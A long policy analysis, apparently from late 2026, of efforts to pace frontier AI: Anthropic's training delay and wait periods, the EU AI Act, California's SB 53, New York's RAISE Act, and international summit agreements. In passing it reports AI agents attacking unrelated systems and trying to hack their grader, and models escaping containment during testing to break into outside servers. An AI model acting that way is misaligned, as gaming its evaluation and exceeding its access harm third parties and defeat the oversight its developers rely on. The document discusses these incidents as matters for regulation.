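Even if the whole delay is real, it may postpone dangerous capabilities very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median effect of only two to three days. The group models how AI progress unfolds as AI takes over more of the research, and estimates how much later a milestone arrives when a company or government adopts a measure. Each such estimate is the median of a wide range.

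The result is small because the modelled delay holds up only one pretraining run. During the six weeks, researchers can still improve algorithms, run smaller experiments and refine existing models. When pretraining starts in January, Anthropic should have better methods than it would have had in November, which probably makes up for most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

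The 14-day wait could matter more because every new model must complete it before helping to build its successor, so the delays add up. The group estimated the effect of this wait if it stays in force throughout takeoff, the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The group also estimated the effect of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to impose, generously assuming that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

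| Measure | Median delay, according to Lifland |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

Lifland favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, so he has reason to find Anthropic's steps inadequate. But he also credits the 14-day wait with a larger effect, and his argument about the training delay makes sense without the model.

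Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", which can be true even if Lifland is right. Six weeks is a lot for a company to give up when its rivals are a few months behind, but those rivals keep working, so AI development overall is delayed much less. The delay could also make the next model safer, even if it postpones nothing. Investors were not alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement.

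### What companies have said about pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

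In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, but treated limits on the pace of progress as something for companies and governments to arrange together.

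OpenAI's position is similar. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers (Slashdot, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026). He acknowledged that shifting focus to safety would have a downside (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026) and said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Amodei wants a waiver from American antitrust law so that companies can coordinate. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become.

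These statements go well beyond the agreements with governments, but most of what they propose depends on others joining in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is meanwhile racing to build more capable models, which pushes its rivals to race too. Amodei argues that a leading company can get others to adopt safer practices, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

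### Has the field slowed down?

The best-known request for the whole field to slow down was an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. The institute asked every developer to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. Neither happened. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its intended rival to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI in July.

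Amodei now argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. If he is right, a six-month pause would have done less for safety then than it would now.

Progress has since sped up on the main measures. METR tracks time horizons, meaning how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, it found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which METR published in November 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Between the two reports, the time horizon of the best public models rose from about one hour to as many as 27 hours, although METR used new and harder tasks for the later figure. ABC News reported that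 METR also examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale, also shows no slowdown. In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. A long rise in compute contributed to these gains. Anthropic's 2025 policy, drawing on Epoch's data, estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from 2018 to May 2024.

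Suppose now that every frontier developer had stopped all work on capabilities for six weeks. Six weeks is 1.38 months, so at a doubling time of 3.6 months the developers would have missed 1.38/3.6, or 0.38, of a doubling. Time horizons would end up at 2<sup>−0.38</sup>, or 77 percent, of what they would otherwise have been, which is 23 percent lower. A horizon of 27 hours would be about 21 hours instead. The same sum gives these results for the other measures:

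| Measure | Assumed growth | Level after a six-week halt, compared with no halt |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, recent pace | Doubles every 3.6 months | 23% lower |
| Time horizon, older pace | Doubles every 7 months | 13% lower |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | 1.6 points lower |
| Training compute | 4.2 times a year | 15% lower |

A halt of a given length achieves more when the field is moving faster. But even a complete halt would be hard to see in the data, because the best score on Epoch's index moves in jumps as companies release models. The five-point jump in November was three times the size of the effect in the table. Anthropic's delay would be even harder to detect. Lifland estimates a setback of two to three days for dangerous capabilities, and the same setback would lower time horizons by only 1 to 2 percent.

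A smooth trend therefore doesn't prove that restraint has had no effect. These measures track the best model from any company, so they don't show one company's slowdown if a rival takes the lead. Slowdowns also take time to show up, so delaying a training run from November to January wouldn't change December's scores. A flat trend can also be misleading. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, no rival released a clearly better model for the rest of the year. A chart of released models might have suggested that developers were observing the pause, although Google was training Gemini throughout the summer.

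Some companies could also be holding back while AI speeds up research. Progress might then have been even faster without their restraint, but the trend shows only the combined result, so it isn't evidence of that either. A comparison of companies' internal schedules with the dates they actually trained and released models would be better evidence.

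## Do company promises hold better once they are law?

Companies probably keep promises to disclose information more reliably once those promises are law. Officials can demand answers, and the duty also covers companies that never promised anything. There is much less evidence that law makes companies keep a promise to stop development. The main laws in force, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, set no limit on how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build it. Neither the EU nor California appears to have fined an AI developer under these laws yet.

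### The EU's AI Act

Since August 2025, companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU have had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model may pose "systemic risks", which the AI Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute, they must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks.

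The EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still obey the Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which made no promises at Seoul, must also obey it if they offer their models in Europe.

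The safety chapter makes the Seoul promise firmer. A signatory sets criteria for acceptable risk and goes ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges that the model meets them. This is the nearest that European rules come to a duty to stop development, but the company still writes the criteria. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, therefore works with definitions that companies partly control. For example, a company decides when it has tested enough and need not disclose that it made this choice. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make companies easier to compare but leave the choices to them.

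The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

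The Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It also has few staff for the work, with 36 in its evaluation unit in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### The first use of the EU's powers

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release.

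The requests to the 30 companies concerned copyright. Many developers had published only thin summaries of their training data, or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. For a year, the law had required them to publish a summary, but nobody could fine them during that time. Without enforcement, the legal duty seems to have worked little better than a promise. Companies now have more reason to answer, because the Commission can follow an ignored request with a second one and then a fine.

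Models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during testing in the summer. The OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and the Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, state whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Under a voluntary commitment, the Office could not have required them to provide more than the first set of documents.

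The EU could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The decision may slip to January, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The Commission may lack the legal authority to act. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts testing out of the Commission's reach. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. An escape hardly fits that definition, even though this one involved Hugging Face's real servers. The Commission could still argue that the duty to reduce systemic risks applies throughout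 a model's life. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate a model once it is on the market but has little power over testing, the stage at which these models escaped.

A Commission spokesman said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). After a recall, a company would lose its European customers for that model, but it could still sell the model elsewhere and use it to build the next one.

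### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about whether they are doing so. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

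Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. Employees can also sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger, according to the law firm Steptoe. This protection may matter more than the fines, because employees are often the only people who know that a company has departed from its framework.

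The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case yet, but one public dispute shows how difficult a case could be. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that examined the Seoul promises, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group said that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A court would first have to decide what the framework required.

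SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prohibited this. A penalty for breaking a framework may encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic had already written a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and left its more ambitious policy voluntary.

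California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have prohibited the release of a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required outside audits and a "kill switch", two of the provisions that Silberman and Craig (2025), lawyers at Kilpatrick Townsend, describe as controversial. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, contains none of these provisions.

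New York, like California, dropped a rule that could have kept models off the market but kept a duty to publish. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and allowed fines of up to $30 million, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The agreed version drops the prohibition. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report incidents within 72 hours, and it caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027, so there are no cases under it.

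### Enforcing a promise that no AI law requires

Regulators can sometimes use older laws against a company that breaks a voluntary promise. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements would mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. State attorneys general have similar powers. In 2011, the FTC charged Facebook with deceiving users by breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled by accepting an order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

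A deception case over an AI safety promise would be harder to win than one over a privacy promise. Users could see why a privacy promise mattered to them, but few people choose a chatbot because its maker has promised to halt training in an extreme case. The promise must also be specific enough to be false, which rules out much of the vague wording in safety frameworks. And a company that openly abandons a promise has not necessarily deceived anyone. Deception law therefore works best against a company that falsely claims to be doing something now, such as testing every model.

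Securities law gives investors a similar claim. Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026, so a false statement about safety in its offering documents could make it liable to shareholders who lost money, even if it didn't intend to mislead them. But courts tend to dismiss claims based on vague assurances, and this law protects the value of the shares rather than the public. A company that admits in its filings that it may not pause has also warned its investors, some of whom might object more if it did pause.

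On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings about the danger, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

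If the plaintiffs won, they would affect development more than any agreement has so far, but they are unlikely to win. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property, although the state's supreme court has accepted that money an organisation spends countering a practice can count as such a loss. They must then persuade a judge to halt an industry when legislators have chosen not to.

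Amodei argues that a company should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it has complied with every AI law. He also argues that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability mostly applies after harm has occurred, and no company could pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

### Have the laws changed what companies do?

| Law | Main duties | Can officials stop a model? | Maximum penalty |
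|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document models; test the riskiest ones, reduce their risks and report incidents | Yes, within the EU market | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | It gives them no such power | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | It gives them no such power | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

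The laws have produced some paperwork. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53, and Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. OpenAI might have told European officials anyway, but the Act made staying silent riskier.

There is also good evidence that law can delay a product. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month, until it had added privacy notices and age checks. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU months later than elsewhere, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. In 2024, Meta withheld some models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. These cases mostly involved privacy law, and they delayed release in one region while development continued.

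The most forceful American intervention, the suspension of Fable 5 under export-control powers, did not rest on an AI safety law either. Governments can evidently stop a model if they choose, but these statutes set no conditions under which they are required to do so.

### What Amodei wants Congress to require

In his November essay, Amodei sets out five principles for a federal law:

1. companies must assess the risks of their models
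2. companies must test their models and submit to audits
3. companies must admit embedded evaluators
4. a speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors
5. the law must pace the frontier of AI as a whole

Existing laws cover much of the first principle and part of the second. The third has some support in Europe, where, according to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies. The last two would be new, since they would limit development itself.

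The speed limit would be the 60-to-90-day wait, a longer version of the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying. This rule would cover a company's internal use of its models, which current laws hardly limit. But it would be hard to enforce from outside, because officials would need to know which model an employee had used for which experiment. The embedded evaluators would probably have to check this, so the fourth principle depends on the third.

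Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He has a commercial interest in rules that Anthropic already partly follows, since they would cost its rivals more. But the longer wait and a limit on the whole frontier would bind Anthropic too.

Senators have proposed making review mandatory. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring companies from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million, far more than under SB 53. Neither bill appears to have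 passed, and Amodei's essay treats a federal law as still to be written.

### Would stricter laws be too rigid?

Critics object that the science of AI safety is too young to write into law. A legislature might lock in a poor safety test for years. Compute thresholds also go out of date quickly. If the compute used to train frontier models keeps growing 4.2 times a year, a threshold set at the frontier today will, in two years, cover models trained with about one-eighteenth of the compute used at the frontier.

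Legislators have responded by keeping technical detail out of the statutes. The EU puts it in a Code that is easier to revise than the Act, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. Legislatures can also change a law after passing it. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027, as the European Commission announced. But flexibility can also make a law weaker. SB 53 lets each company set its own standard, which makes it hard to lock in a bad standard but also hard to enforce a good one. A waiting period or a duty to admit inspectors avoids much of this problem, since neither requires agreement on how dangerous a model is.

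The other common objection is that small companies cannot afford lawyers and auditors, so regulation protects large ones. This is partly true of the EU's documentation duties, which apply to general-purpose models well below the frontier. It is much less true of SB 53, whose framework duty starts at $500 million in revenue. But exempting small developers could leave dangerous models unregulated. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", according to Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*. SB 53 has the same gap. The gap matters less for limiting the pace of frontier development, because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and they can all afford the legal costs.

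## What have governments agreed with one another about AI?

Governments have agreed to study frontier AI, test it and warn one another about accidents, but they have not agreed to limit how large a model may be, how much compute a company may use to train it or how soon the next one may follow. The agreements with the most signatories contain the weakest commitments. At least one of the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, has stayed out of nearly all the more demanding agreements.

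### The summit declarations

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. Its main achievement was that both the United States and China signed. The signatories agreed to identify the risks, study them together and develop their own policies, but the declaration did not require any government to restrain a company. China did not join a separate statement at the same summit that supported government testing of models before release.

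The summit commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. The report would probably not exist without the summit. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, but these depended less on the summit. Britain already had a taskforce doing similar work, and the American institute's main job was to carry out an executive order that President Biden had signed two days before the summit.

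At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work out the thresholds at which a model's capabilities pose severe risks, and to discuss proposals before the next summit. China attended but did not sign. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, set no thresholds. The only ones available were those that companies had written for themselves in the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul.

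About 60 governments, including China and India, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined, for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. A year later in New Delhi, the United States signed a declaration that stressed voluntary measures. The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, and the focus of the declarations moved from catastrophic harm towards innovation and access.

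### The G7, the United Nations and the Council of Europe

The G7's Hiroshima code of October 2023 lists eleven actions for developers, such as testing models and reporting their limits publicly. It also states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. The code does not define "substantial", and each company decides whether its own models pose such risks.

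The G7 later added a reporting scheme, run since February 2025 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers without judging whether they are true. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer did. The scheme makes companies easier to compare, though several participants were already publishing much of the same information.

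In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern AI. The panel's 40 experts write an annual report on AI's risks and benefits, but they may not prescribe policy or cover military AI. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and the United States voted against. In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

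The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty among these agreements. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature. It takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. A year after it opened, it had more than a dozen signatories, none of which had ratified it.

Even a fully ratified convention would hardly affect frontier development. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This research exclusion covers most of the time a company spends training a model. A party can either apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or take "other appropriate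 measures". Parties must assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on particular uses of AI, but they don't have to impose one.

### Military AI

The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in February 2023. States that endorse it agree to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch them off. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The first version also included a provision for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which was removed from the revised version that other states endorsed.

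Support for the statements issued at summits on responsible military AI has declined since 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a call to action in The Hague that year. A similar number backed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and both the United States and China declined.

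Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a new treaty. Many states are frustrated with this, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with Russia opposed, for further consultations in New York, where no state has a veto. The Geneva group had until the end of 2026 to finish the elements of a possible agreement. States would still have to negotiate and ratify it, and it would cover weapons rather than the general-purpose models that an army might build into them.

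### The United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold a second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting.

The Lima statement committed the United States to little that was new, since it had adopted the same policy of human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2022. China made a slightly larger concession because it had not previously stated this policy in public, although nobody has shown that it planned to automate the decision. Neither country can verify that the other is complying. The statement may still be useful if it makes a future leader or general more reluctant to propose automating the decision.

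Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel and the November dialogue at their Washington summit in September 2026. Officials had prepared for the agreement at trade consultations the weekend before, where they had "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on AI, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Both governments announced the channel and the dialogue. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details, as the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

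Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the two governments have not settled which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what form a warning would take. If a Chinese company's agent broke into outside servers, as OpenAI's did this summer, Beijing might see the break-in as something to report through the channel, a private embarrassment or a state secret.

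The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Two months later, Xinhua's English report on the next summit still used "artificial intelligence". The name matters little, but adopting it was the easiest part of the Washington agreement to carry out, and the two governments seem to have understood that part differently.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to cover testing methods and ways of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times. Neither government appears to have announced that a session took place. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

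### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, with trade and technology disputes also on the agenda (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The most important claims about AI come from interviews two Americans gave afterwards.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches.

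Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the trip's major achievements. He described the agreement in two ways, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The broader version is that humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the narrower is that no major military operation begins without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would violate the broader version but probably not the narrower one. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision.

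The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither agreement. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The only agreement it mentions is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
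|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | Incident channel, dialogue by November, "super intelligence" as the shared name | Incident channel and a dialogue in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: safety | Trump: both leaders favour at least "minimum guardrails" | Xi called for coordination on safety risks; no agreement reported |
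| Shenzhen, November 2026: military | Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions, or at least in major ones | Xi called for AI to stay under human control; no military agreement reported |

China has not denied either American claim, and Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's. But Xi had used almost the same words in Washington in September, so they are weak evidence of a new agreement. If China's military fielded an autonomous weapon, the only published Chinese promise the United States could cite would be the one on nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

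The United States and China both have reason to fear an AI catastrophe, but they also see AI as central to their military and economic competition. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that this makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Agreements that don't affect who is ahead, such as the nuclear statement and the incident channel, are easier to reach. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

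### Agreements without the two leaders

Other governments have become more ambitious since the summer's incidents. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), backed by the leaders of countries such as Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore and by the European Commission. The leaders want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

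Such an institution would go well beyond anything in the summit declarations, but so far the signatories have only asked others to explore it. The United States and China are not among them, so it is doubtful that the initiative can produce global rules (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026).

A second Paris text followed on 9 November. Nine governments signed it, among them Britain, France, Canada and Japan, together with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating models and to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

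The Paris Declaration also covers training, while the other declarations described here concentrate on testing, release or use. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". The declaration doesn't specify when they must use these mechanisms. Any company can already halt a training run by turning off the computers, but the commitment may require more for internal use, where a company could have thousands of AI agents working at once and might struggle to find and stop them all.

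Britain and Norway issued a statement three days later. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers defence, computing power, security and international governance.

### The proposals on the table

Singapore has proposed the most formal structure. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September that states should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Such a treaty sets out principles and creates institutions, but leaves specific limits to later agreements. Balakrishnan also suggested an international body to set technical standards, as existing bodies do for telecommunications and nuclear technology.

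Balakrishnan does not want the convention to stop AI development, arguing that the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake make it too late to call for a halt, according to Garekar (2026) in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. He asked instead for clear limits on what autonomous systems may do and for ways to intervene when they misbehave. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

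Singapore's other proposal, which is smaller and could start sooner, is a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents that its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested in October. It is modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to report about each, then work out how to exchange the information securely. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Wong made the suggestion at a virtual meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission.

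Most of what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but governments and businesses that use the models also see them fail. The pilot has an advantage over many AI agreements because Singapore can collect reports of these failures from its own banks and hospitals without permission from Washington or Beijing. But users would not see what goes wrong inside a company before release, such as the summer's escapes, which happened during testing.

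Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to use it to bring in the absent powers, as its members include both the United States and China. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced a planned "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but the announced subjects do not include a limit on such self-improvement.

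The G20's size is also a weakness because it normally works by consensus. The compact can be only about as strict as the least willing member will accept, and Trump has just rejected global regulation. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the negotiations are slow, Britain could spend 2027 with neither the principles nor a bill.

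### Does any of these texts limit development?

No, but five contain wording that comes close to a limit on development or use:

| Text | Closest wording to a limit | Why it does not bind |
|---|---|---|
| G7 code, 2023 | Organisations should not develop systems that pose substantial risks | Each company judges what is substantial |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Governments will develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk | The Paris summit set none |
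| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Parties assess whether they need a moratorium or ban | It concerns particular uses, and most research is exempt |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | States convene when models cross capability thresholds | The institution and the thresholds do not exist |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Developers can shut models down during training | Nothing specifies when they must |

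Governments have instead produced mostly knowledge and contacts. The safety institutes have formed an international network and tested models from several leading companies. The International AI Safety Report gives governments a common account of the evidence. This work would be useful for a stricter agreement, because negotiators need a way to measure capability before they can set a capability threshold.

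### Do weak agreements grow strong?

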